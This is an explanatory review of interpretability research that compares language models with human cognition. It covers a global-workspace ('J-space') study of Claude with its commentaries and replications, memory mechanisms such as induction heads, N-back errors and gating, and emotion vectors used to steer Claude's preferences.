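This is similar to an interchange intervention, but the J-lens comes from ordinary text and isn't fitted to the answers the researchers expect. A successful swap is therefore better evidence that the model was already using the direction.

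### How often the swaps work

Report is the least surprising of the five properties, because the J-lens picks out directions that affect what the model says. The researchers therefore also obtained a representation of each concept without the lens, from Claude's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about lightning". They split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside contained only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the part outside.

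Reasoning is a more demanding test. In 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model hadn't computed the answer yet. This is evidence against the objection that the swap works because the direction for "spider" already contains a bit of "eight". When Claude Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

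The results are weakest for flexible use. The researchers tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The new answer became the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were barely active in the J-space before the swap. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or may represent them in directions that the J-lens doesn't find.

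### Swapping Spanish for French

Gurnee and colleagues ran the experiment that best distinguishes a workspace from ordinary processing. They gave Claude several tasks based on a short Spanish passage that never names its language, then repeated the tasks with the "Spanish" and "French" directions swapped.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
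| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question changed on nearly every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. "Spanish" was active in the J-space during every task. The model evidently has at least two ways of using the fact that a text is in Spanish, and only one goes through the J-space.

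This conclusion is limited because the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so Claude could still draw on unaltered activations from the passage when it continued the text. In a related experiment, they intervened at every position while Claude continued a passage with lines of about 46 characters, which requires keeping track of line length. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't change where Claude broke the line, but no numbers appeared in the J-space during this task, so there was little to swap.

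Numbers did appear in the J-space when the question required them. When asked for the length of a line, Claude said 46 before the swap and 65 after it. When asked only for the first letter of the number, it changed its answer from F to S. The same information can therefore stay outside the J-space during routine writing and enter it when a question requires it, much as a person can walk without thinking about their feet but attend to them when asked.

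### Removing the contents of the J-space

If flexible reasoning depends on the J-space, a model should lose that ability when the J-space is emptied. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to say next, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop it from giving its answer.

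Accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero under the heaviest ablation. Predictions of ordinary text changed far less. Claude could still answer multiple-choice questions, find answers in a passage and judge whether a sentence was grammatical, but it became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell less when Claude wrote out its working, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

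The researchers interpret this as a division between flexible and automatic processing, but another division fits the tasks almost as well. The abilities that survived mostly involve choosing between options or copying words from a text, while those that suffered involve producing something new. Fluent continuations of ordinary text count against this alternative, but a further test is needed to distinguish the two explanations. The researchers also admit that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need it, but then it would be true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the J-space. Future experiments should classify tasks as flexible or automatic before testing whether they need the J-space.

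A workspace should also broadcast its contents. The multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and some attention heads specialised in copying J-space contents from one token to later ones. To test these heads, the researchers added a concept such as "lightning" to Claude's activations while it read a message, then asked whether it detected an implanted thought. Claude normally named the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after the researchers ablated the top 1% of the copying heads. Ablating random heads from the same layers had no such effect.

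### Comparison with the brain's workspace

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache have spent decades developing a version of the theory that specifies which neurons form the workspace and how they behave. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They see close parallels with the brain's workspace in the J-space's role in report and reasoning, its wide influence and the way routine processes bypass it. Nobody built this division between the J-space and routine processes into the model, and Dehaene and Naccache suggest that brains and transformers may have arrived at the same solution for flexible processing.

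They also list differences, the first being how information enters the workspace. When a faint image becomes just strong enough for a person to notice, activity across much of the brain increases suddenly after about a quarter of a second, which neuroscientists call ignition. An image at the threshold sometimes triggers ignition and sometimes doesn't, with few cases in between. Dehaene and Naccache proposed showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast. J-space activity should switch on abruptly, while activity in earlier layers should increase smoothly.

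The Anthropic researchers responded with a test that used words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the last word with a blend of two countries,

$$(1-\alpha)\, e_B + \alpha\, e_A ,$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the vectors with which the model starts processing each name. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, activations in the early layers moved gradually from country B to country A. From about the layer where the J-space begins to hold meaningful words, they stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other.

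This is an all-or-none choice, but it differs from ignition in two ways. First, the blend always contained at least one country at substantial strength, so the experiment tested which content becomes dominant, not whether weak content enters the workspace at all. Second, the jump occurred in the activations as a whole, although it developed somewhat faster in the J-space. Janiak and colleagues had already found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of transformers, so they may be a common feature of trained networks, with or without a workspace. The test with faint images would be more informative.

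Another concern was that the J-space holds about 25 active directions, whereas people can usually keep only three or four items in working memory. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of the directions were aspects of a single idea, and further analysis supported this. When Claude read a list of 80 unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any time across all its layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When Claude read a list of animals, nearly all the animals appeared in the J-space after a few words, including ones Claude had not yet read. A single colour word then displaced most of them. The J-space therefore seems to hold the topic of a list rather than a record of its words.

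People find it hard to do two demanding tasks at once, which the theory attributes to competition for the workspace. Claude could represent two concepts even at the same token, but it did worse at solving a multi-step sum while thinking about something else. Dehaene and Naccache describe this loss as moderate and consider it unclear whether the limit is like the human one.

Two further tests borrowed from psychology gave more specific results. In one, Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early layers of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to name a different country. People likewise need the prefrontal cortex to suppress an obvious response. In the other test, the first word of a sequence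 determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Preliminary results indicate that removing the J-space's contents impaired the prediction only when irrelevant words separated the two. Similarly, in conditioning experiments, people can learn that two overlapping events go together without being aware of it, but need awareness if there is a delay between them.

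Other differences are physical. The theory predicts that the brain has special workspace neurons with long connections, packed most densely in the prefrontal cortex and other association areas. The J-space has no dedicated units and uses the same ones as everything else the model represents. Dehaene and Naccache note that recordings from monkeys hint at a similar overlap in the prefrontal cortex.

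The lack of recurrence is more serious, because it affects how the computation is organised in time. Loops between brain regions keep a thought active for as long as a person attends to it. A transformer has no such loops within a forward pass, but it has exact access to earlier tokens, so its workspace can reuse a thought without keeping it active. It also does nothing between inputs, whereas a resting brain remains active. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events.

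### A set of representations or a single workspace

Anthropic published this commentary with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one of the others, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters the stream and what the stream affects. The strongest is that the stream works as global workspace theory describes, by connecting specialised modules and broadcasting to all of them.

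They find the evidence for available representations strong but aren't yet convinced there is a unified stream. Representations useful for arithmetic and for stories might each influence the model through separate circuits, with little effect on one another. The J-lens would find both, because it selects any direction with a large effect on future words. The specialised copying heads suggest a shared mechanism, but their scores are averages, so each head might carry only some kinds of content. Nobody has yet explained how information gets into the J-space.

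The claim about modules has less support. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of separate modules outside the J-space. The localiser experiments don't provide it either, since they produced good evidence of specialised units only for language. A model may instead consist of many overlapping circuits, in which case it's unclear what broadcasting to every module would mean. The same is true of brains to some extent, because scientists also dispute how modular they are.

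Butlin and colleagues also distinguish the J-space from the true workspace, if there is one. The J-lens has a direction for "dog" because that is a single token, but it may have none for a concept that takes several tokens to write. A count based on the J-space, as in the capacity experiments, could therefore miss many of the concepts active in the model.

### Replications on open models

The remaining commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind. Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but doesn't take a position on whether it amounts to a global workspace. According to Nanda, this memory would develop because many later circuits might need the same result. For example, a model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves the fact that Jordan played basketball before the text shows whether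 that fact is needed. It helps those later circuits if the model always represents basketball in the same direction.

With two junior researchers, Nanda tried to reproduce the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model from Alibaba with public weights. The results were mixed:

- **Report.** Swapping concepts changed the model's answers in the expected direction, but only weakly.
- **Deliberate control.** Telling the model to think of something had moderate success.
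- **Other languages.** Both reading and swapping concepts worked when the model answered in a language other than English.
- **Layers.** The workspace layers were less distinct than in Claude and seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands.
- **Facts with an intermediate step.** Swapping the intermediate concept worked to some extent, but swapping the answer always worked better.
- **Rhymes and arithmetic.** Neither experiment replicated, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model.

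The result for facts with an intermediate step matters most for the workspace claim. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" are related, swapping one country for another may change the capital directly, without the model reasoning from country to capital. In Claude, the intermediate swap takes effect earlier, which is evidence against this explanation. No result yet rules it out in Qwen, perhaps because the questions were too easy.

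Anthropic has released its code, and the website Neuronpedia has published lenses for dozens of open models, so others can now repeat the work. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies one of these lenses to Google's Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" is the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, before words for body parts such as "legs" replace it. This shows that a much smaller model represents the spider. The article doesn't report swapping the word in Gemma, so it doesn't show that the model uses this representation to reach its answer.

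## Do language models have anything like human memory?

Neel Nanda has suggested that language models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. The term comes from psychology, where it refers to one of several memory systems. Working memory holds a few items for immediate use, such as a phone number while you dial it. Episodic memory is memory of particular events, such as yesterday's breakfast. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France, which most people know without remembering when they learned it.

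A language model can keep information in only two places, its weights and its context. The context consists of the text the model is working on and the activations that text produces.

| Memory system in people | Closest counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Working memory | The context, and the attention heads that select from it |
| Episodic memory | Retrieval of an earlier passage from the context |
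| Semantic memory | The weights |

A model's weights resemble semantic memory in that both build up slowly from many experiences and rarely keep a record of each one. Working and episodic memory have the same counterpart in a model, since it keeps a word from a moment ago and one from 50 pages back in the same way. Most of the detailed research concerns working and episodic memory.

### Induction heads and free recall

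Suppose a text contains the random words "light cat table water" and, later, "light cat". The only clue to the next word is that "table" followed "cat" the first time. An induction head is an attention head that finds the earlier "cat" and copies the word after it.

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, and the two can work together in two known ways. In one, the earlier head adds to the residual stream at "table" the information that the previous word was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head then attends to "table" because that position holds this information. In the other, the earlier head attends to the first "cat" and copies information about its position to the second "cat". The induction head then attends to the position right after the first "cat".

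People do something similar in free recall experiments, in which psychologists show them a list of words and ask them to recall the words in any order. Someone who has just said "cat" is more likely to continue with a word that was near it on the list than with a distant one. They are also more likely to move forwards through the list than backwards.

An influential explanation is the context maintenance and retrieval model, a mathematical model of human recall. It assumes that the mind maintains a slowly changing context, which works as a blend of recent words. Each new word $i$ fades the old context a little and adds something of its own:

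$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{IN}} .$$

Here $t_i$ is the context after word $i$, $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is what the word adds, and $\beta$ sets how fast the context changes. Memory links each word to the context that was present just before it. Recalling "cat" later brings back both the context always associated with "cat" and the context in which it appeared on this list. The first joined the blend only after the person read "cat", so it cues later words. The second resembles the contexts of the words before and after "cat".

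The table shows this calculation for the four-word list, with $\rho = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.6$, assuming that the words have nothing else in common. The last column weights the word's own context at 20% and the context from the list at 80%.

| Possible next word | Place relative to "cat" | Match with the word's own context | Match with the context from the list | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | One before | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
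| table | One after | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| water | Two after | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

With these values, "table" comes first, then "light", then "water", which is the order people typically show.

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, noticed that this account has the same two steps as the second kind of induction head. Going from a word to its old context corresponds to finding the earlier "cat" and copying its position. Going from that context to the next word corresponds to the induction head's own step. The arithmetic is also alike. If $f_i$ stands for word $i$, the links between words and contexts form a matrix $M$, and looking up the present word $f_k$ gives

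$$M f_k = \Big( \sum_i t_{i-1} f_i^{\top} \Big) f_k = \sum_i (f_i \cdot f_k)\, t_{i-1} .$$

The result is a sum of old contexts, each weighted by how well its word matches the current word. An attention head computes the same kind of sum, but first converts the match scores into weights that add up to one.

Ji-An and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way by giving 12 of them a random sequence twice and measuring how strongly each head attended to words at various distances from the match. They then fitted the memory model's four parameters to each head. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve that also had four parameters. The fitted values of $\beta$ were in the human range. Ablating the 10% of heads that fitted best made most of the models they tested worse at using earlier text to predict later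 text than ablating random heads did.

Ji-An and colleagues go beyond a likeness in behaviour by proposing matching steps and testing whether the heads matter. But they acknowledge that the ablation doesn't show that the human-like part of the heads' behaviour is what matters. The context in the memory model also changes with every word, whereas many transformers use the same position codes for every text. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that deeper models may build up something like a changing context in the residual stream, but nobody has shown this.

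### Recall that is sharper than a person's

Later experiments looked at what models predict as well as where their heads attend. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) studied when the pattern appears. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 from scratch and regularly gave them 500 common tokens in random order, followed by a repeat of one from the middle. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of the token that had originally followed the repeated one rose roughly tenfold. Ablating the induction heads, about 5% of all heads, removed the effect.

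The heads' attention mostly faded within two to four tokens after the match and showed no gradual decline across the tokens before it. People tend to recall neighbouring items together over a wide range of time scales, whether the items were seconds or minutes apart. Mistry and colleagues found no sign of such a broad context in their models.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, ran a similar test on four families of larger models, with 7 to 9 billion weights. They averaged the results over 5,000 random word orders so that the effects of the words' meanings would cancel out. Most of the models gave a clearly raised probability to the word right after the match and similar probabilities to nearly all the others, including the word just before it. Llama was an exception, with almost no preference for any position.

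In a second test, Bajaj and colleagues showed models ten lists of 14 letters. A copy followed each of the first nine, and the models had to copy the tenth. Llama now moved correctly from one letter to the next 98% of the time, so it could recall letters in order when given examples of doing so. Ablating 50 induction heads reduced this to 28%, while ablating 50 random heads reduced it only to 90%. Ablating 100 random heads was almost as harmful as ablating 100 induction heads, so the comparison is informative only for smaller ablations.

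These results don't necessarily conflict with the good fit that Ji-An and colleagues found, because the measurements were different. Ji-An and colleagues compared human recall with attention scores before the model turns them into shares. That step exaggerates differences, so scores that are spread across several neighbouring words can become attention concentrated on one. Transformers may also benefit less from a broad context than people do. In the memory model, a broad context is useful because human memory is unreliable, and if the next word is lost, its neighbours can still keep recall going. A transformer has exact access to every earlier word, and repeated text usually continues exactly as before, so training does little to encourage attention to the neighbouring words.

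Copying the next word is also a fairly easy test of episodic memory. A harder test is to tell similar events apart and recall the right one from a fragment, which neuroscientists regard as a special function of the hippocampus. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) placed five three-token episodes within long stretches of random tokens. All five had the same middle token, as in "BAH", "CAF" and "XAM", so a prompt ending in "XA" should produce "M". The four transformers mostly gave the right token the highest probability, with smaller peaks for the endings of the other episodes. Ablating induction heads often made the endings harder to separate.

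The study also tested three models built partly or wholly from state-space or recurrent layers, which summarise earlier tokens in a state that is updated at each step. When a token reappeared, these models also tended to predict the token that had followed it before, although two of them have no attention heads. The recall pattern can therefore arise without the circuit that produces it in transformers, so finding the pattern in people is weak evidence that the brain has a similar circuit.

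### Why models fail the N-back task

The N-back task is a standard way to strain working memory. A person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter $N$ places earlier. Suppose $N$ is 2 and the letters are k, r, t, s, r. The letter two places before the last r is t, so the right answer is no. But another r appears three places back, and people often wrongly answer yes to such near matches, which psychologists call lures.

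Language models also fall for lures and get worse as $N$ grows. This is odd, because the letters stay in the context and the model can't forget them. Since shared errors can have different causes, Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, looked for the cause inside 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. There were two candidates:

- **Imprecise attention.** The heads can't separate the target from its neighbours, so they pick up the wrong letter.
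- **Interference at readout.** The heads find the right item, but the letters of other items also influence the activations that decide the answer.

Gong measured performance by sensitivity, or $d'$, which is 0 for guessing and rises as a model gets better at telling matches from non-matches. The median $d'$ fell from 2.57 at $N = 1$ to 0.91 at $N = 4$. At $N = 2$, the models wrongly accepted 79% of lures next to the target but only 4% of other non-matching letters.

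Gong found the heads responsible by replacing one head's output at a time with its output from a sequence that had a different target letter. The decisive trials were those on which a model missed a true match. If imprecise attention caused these misses, attention should have been in the wrong place, but this happened on only 16% of misses at $N = 2$ and 7% at $N = 3$.

In more than 90% of false alarms to lures, by contrast, a neighbour of the target, usually the lure, received more attention than the target. Gong attributes this to the heads searching for the current letter wherever it is, and says the model should then check its position. Information about position was available in the model's activations. A simple classifier that read them could tell matches from lures almost perfectly at $N = 2$, and correctly identified 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches.

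A model can contain information that it doesn't use, so Gong also tested the effect of an intervention. The table gives the median change in sensitivity for $N$ from 2 to 4.

| Intervention | Change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the letter information from every item except the target | +0.60 |
| Remove a random part of the activations of the same size | −0.03 |
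| Remove the target's letter | −1.54 |
| Replace the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |

Blurring the other letters helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and $N$. With blurring, the largest model did better at 3-back than it did at 2-back without it.

The evidence for interference is strong for missed matches but less clear for lures. Blurring a lure's letter stops it from influencing the answer, but also makes the lure harder for an attention head to find, because the head searches by letter. The improvement could therefore come partly from attention no longer going to the wrong place. Blurring only the information the heads copy, and not the information they search by, would separate the two effects.

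Gong's results fit theories in which people also keep the items in mind but confuse them when they try to use them. The human evidence is behavioural, though, so we don't know whether the brain also finds the right item and then misreads it. Even so, the study is a good example of how to get from an error that people and models share to the mechanism behind it. It started with two explanations that predict the same mistakes, found a measurement for which they predict different results, and then changed the model's activations to test which proposed cause affected the mistakes.

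The limit doesn't seem to come from the transformer design. Gong trained small transformers only on the N-back task, and those with two layers and suitable position codes kept a $d'$ above 4 at every $N$ up to 6. Language models' human-like weakness apparently comes from something about learning from ordinary text rather than from a shortage of room. It can be explained without a limited-capacity workspace filling up.

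### Information that is out of date

Models don't always respond to interference as people do. A nurse who reads a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125 has little trouble saying that the latest value is 125. Earlier values can make the latest one harder to recall, which psychologists call proactive interference. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested this in models by streaming values from 46 categories, such as tools and landforms, in mixed order, with up to 400 values per category. The models then had to give the latest value in each category.

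Each time the number of updates doubled, a model's accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the right category. Accuracy also depended on how many categories a model had to report. With the length of the stream fixed, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but right less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46. Larger models stayed accurate through more updates, but a larger context window made no significant difference.

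According to earlier studies cited by Wang and Sun, people's accuracy drops at first and then levels off because they detach an old value from its category before attaching the new one. People can also forget on request. When Wang and Sun told models to forget all earlier updates, accuracy hardly improved, and many errors were now values from just before the instruction. Accuracy improved much more when they inserted a fake exchange in which the assistant had already answered a question about the earlier values, which made those values look like part of a finished task.

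Wang and Sun tested no people, and their longest streams, at 18,400 values, would be too long for anyone to sit through. Their tests ended in May 2025, so the scores don't describe current models. The clearest difference between people and models is what happens after an instruction to forget. A person can use the instruction to change what is in memory, but a transformer still has the old values in its context and has to ignore them each time it answers.

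### Gates that open and close

Neuroscientists use the term "gating" for the brain's control over working memory. In a leading theory, the prefrontal cortex holds items in separate clusters of neurons, and the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, control access to those clusters. An input gate determines whether a new item enters and which cluster stores it, while an output gate determines which stored item affects behaviour now.

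In the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Carney researchers show that large language model AIs can reproduce mechanisms*, the neuroscientist Michael Frank gives the example of a text message that asks you to book dinner for six, mentions that Mary is gluten free, and also asks for groceries. Input gating stores the dinner and the groceries separately. When you choose a restaurant, output gating retrieves Mary's diet but not the groceries.

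Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, asked whether a transformer would learn something similar. Each step of their task specifies a symbol and one of two registers, and the model has to determine whether that register already holds that symbol. Each step also includes an instruction to store the new symbol or ignore it.

A transformer with two layers and four attention heads learned to do this perfectly. In its second layer, the keys worked as input gates. Steps marked "store" received 87% of the attention and steps marked "ignore" received 0.4%. The researchers changed "store" to "ignore" in a copy of the input and transplanted only the resulting keys into the original run. Attention moved away from that step every time. The queries worked as output gates. When the question concerned the other register, they selected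 that register's latest stored symbol.

The interventions make this good evidence about how the small network works. But the network had only four attention heads and learned only this task, so the Carney Institute's description of it as "ChatGPT-like" overstates the similarity. The experiment shows that attention can learn to gate when a task demands it, but not whether a language model learns this from ordinary text. Wang and Sun's results suggest that the models of early 2025 gated poorly. Also, a closed gate in the brain keeps an item out of memory, whereas in the transformer the ignored symbol is still there but gets no attention.

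### Attention and the hippocampus

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) drew the most exact link between transformers and a brain structure in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*. They started from the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. The model must predict what it will see next as it moves around. Suppose it sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig, and then west. It has never gone west from the pig, but these four moves lead back to the start, so it should expect the cat.

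The machine keeps track of its location by adding up its movements. At every step, it binds the location to what it sees there in a combined pattern $p$, and adds the pattern to a memory matrix. It can later retrieve the whole pattern from either half, which answers questions such as "what did I see the last time I was here?" If $q$ is the partial cue, one step of retrieval gives

$$q M = q \sum_{\tau} p_\tau^{\top} p_\tau = \sum_{\tau} (q \cdot p_\tau)\, p_\tau .$$

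This is again a sum of stored items, each weighted by how well it matches the cue. Whittington and colleagues conclude that the hippocampal model and the transformer are closely related mathematically.

They then built a transformer to match the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, with three changes to the usual design. Queries and keys used only the location, values used only the sensory input, and the network computed each location code from the previous one and the latest movement. After training on many simulated spaces, some of its location codes resembled grid cells. Units that stood for individual memories were active in particular places, like place cells in the hippocampus. The transformer also learned faster than the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine.

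Language models don't have these changes, and they learn from text instead of movement. Grid-like codes are also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since most of the thousands of navigation networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained never formed them. Whittington and colleagues base their claim on the mathematics rather than on the resemblance between the cells.

However, the same weighted sum also describes the context model of free recall, and would describe almost any memory that retrieves items by similarity, so it isn't specific to the hippocampus. Storage also differs, because the hippocampal model adds every memory to one matrix of fixed size, where memories can blur together, whereas a transformer keeps a separate key and value for each token.

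Whittington and colleagues also point out that people with severe damage to the hippocampus can still talk and understand speech, which is a problem for comparing language models to the hippocampus. If transformers resemble the brain because they are good at language, the resemblance should lie mainly in the cortex. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the cortex may contain a short-term version of the same memory, which people could use for language without the hippocampus.

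### What models don't keep

A person may remember a conversation a year later. The hippocampus starts to form the memory within seconds, and over the following weeks and months some of it becomes more stable and less dependent on the hippocampus. Neuroscientists call this process consolidation. It connects episodic memory to semantic memory, because many separate events can leave behind general knowledge.

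A language model has no such connection. Its weights stay fixed in use, so it loses everything from a conversation once the context is gone. Training does change the weights, but it isn't a slower version of the same process, because it uses text that developers chose rather than a record of the model's own activity. A model may be able to recite a famous speech from its weights, but that is closer to knowing a poem by heart than to remembering the afternoon one learned it.

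Many assistants now have a memory tool, a program that saves notes from earlier conversations and inserts the relevant ones into the context. The whole system can then mention something the user said last year. Its outward behavior can even match what neuroscientists expect of a hippocampus, because it keeps similar conversations in separate notes and can find a whole note from a fragment.

Hippocampal indexing theory, which Whittington and colleagues build into their transformer, holds that the hippocampus stores an index to the patterns that were active across the cortex during an event and uses it to reactivate them. A memory tool, by contrast, stores a summary in words. The model reads the summary as it would read anyone else's and computes new activations from it. A person with amnesia who relies on a diary is in a similar position.

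Developers could make a model's memory more like the brain's in two ways. They could save the model's activations from a conversation and restore them later from a partial cue, which would resemble the hippocampal index. They could also train the model regularly on its own past conversations, which would resemble consolidation if the model gained general knowledge without losing what it already knew. Either would give researchers a mechanism to compare with the hippocampus, but it would be one that people designed rather than one the model developed by learning to predict text.

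## Do language models have anything like human emotion?

When a user's dog has died, an assistant may write that it is sorry, but we can't tell from that sentence what produced it. Saying that a model has emotions could mean three things. The model could represent emotion concepts, as a reader does when they understand that a character is grieving. It could have states that function as emotions, such as one that does what fear does for an animal that has noticed a predator. Or it could feel something. A model could represent grief well without having any state that works like grief, and it could have such a state without feeling anything.

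### From stories to vectors

The most detailed evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for internal representations of 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless".

The researchers first had Claude write short stories about each emotion. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, for a total of 1,200 per emotion and about 205,000 in all. They told Claude never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and circumstances.

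The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Averaging over the 1,200 stories gave one activation, $\bar h_e$, for each emotion $e$. From this they subtracted the average over all the emotions:

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171} \sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'} .$$

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. It may leave differences unrelated to emotion, since happy stories might, for instance, contain more dialogue than sad ones. The researchers therefore recorded activations on emotionally neutral conversations and found the directions in which these varied most, taking enough directions to account for half the variance. They then removed these directions from every emotion vector.

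Suppose there are two emotions and each activation consists of only three numbers. The third number tracks how much dialogue a text contains, and it varies a lot in neutral conversations.

| Step | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | (5, 3, 2) | (5, −3, 0) |
| Subtract the mean of both, (5, 0, 1) | (0, 3, 1) | (0, −3, −1) |
| Remove the dialogue direction | (0, 3, 0) | (0, −3, 0) |

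To measure an emotion in new text, the researchers checked how far the model's activations pointed along that emotion's vector, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In documents unrelated to the stories, the vectors were most active on passages that illustrated the corresponding emotion. The vectors also made related words more likely, such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely" for "sad", and "urgent" and "bankrupt" for "desperate".

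### A dangerous dose of Tylenol

A vector could pass these checks just by responding to emotional words. To rule this out, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which only a number changed, such as the dose of the painkiller Tylenol that a user reports taking for back pain. Claude's representation of fear became stronger as the dose reached unsafe levels, according to *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary from the Luo Lab, a neurobiology laboratory at Stanford.

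A variant of this message shows where in the model the change happens. The user feels great, has just taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, and asks for help getting more. In the early layers, the "terrified" vector did not differ systematically between the two doses. In the later layers, it was more active for the larger dose, and the gap was widest at the last token before Claude's reply. The user expresses only delight, so the vector can't be copying the user's mood. Claude must have combined the dose with what it knows about overdoses. But a pharmacist could recognise the danger just as quickly without being terrified, so the test is evidence only that Claude has a concept it applies intelligently, not that it has an emotion.

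### The geometry of the vectors

Psychologists often arrange emotions along two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how intense or activated it is. Joy and contentment are both pleasant, but joy has higher arousal.

Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the emotion vectors differed most. The first direction accounted for 26% of the variation and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, positions along the first direction correlated with people's ratings of valence at 0.81, and positions along the second correlated with their ratings of arousal at 0.66.

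The researchers call these correlations with human psychology unsurprising. They expect that a simple embedding model, which turns each text into one list of numbers, might find similar structure in their stories or even in the emotion words alone. "Sad" and "miserable" occur in similar sentences, so almost any system that learns from text will place them close together. The same explanation applies to GPT-4o's human-like ratings of emotional words. The geometry is a useful check that the vectors mean what their labels suggest, but it is poor evidence that models and people share a mechanism.

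### Steering Claude's preferences

Interventions are more informative. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked Claude which it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They took the option the model scored higher as its choice and converted the choices into Elo ratings.

Elo is the rating system used in chess. It turns the results of many contests into one number per player, in such a way that the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. On the usual chess scale, a player with rating $R_A$ beats one with rating $R_B$ with probability

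$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}} .$$

This experiment rates activities like players in a game, and an activity wins when Claude chooses it over another. Two activities with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

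Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model by adding a vector to its activations on the words that named half of the activities, leaving the other half unsteered. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the chess scale, an activity that had won half its contests against an unsteered rival would now win 77% of them with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the steering effects closely matched the pattern of the original correlations (a correlation of 0.85).

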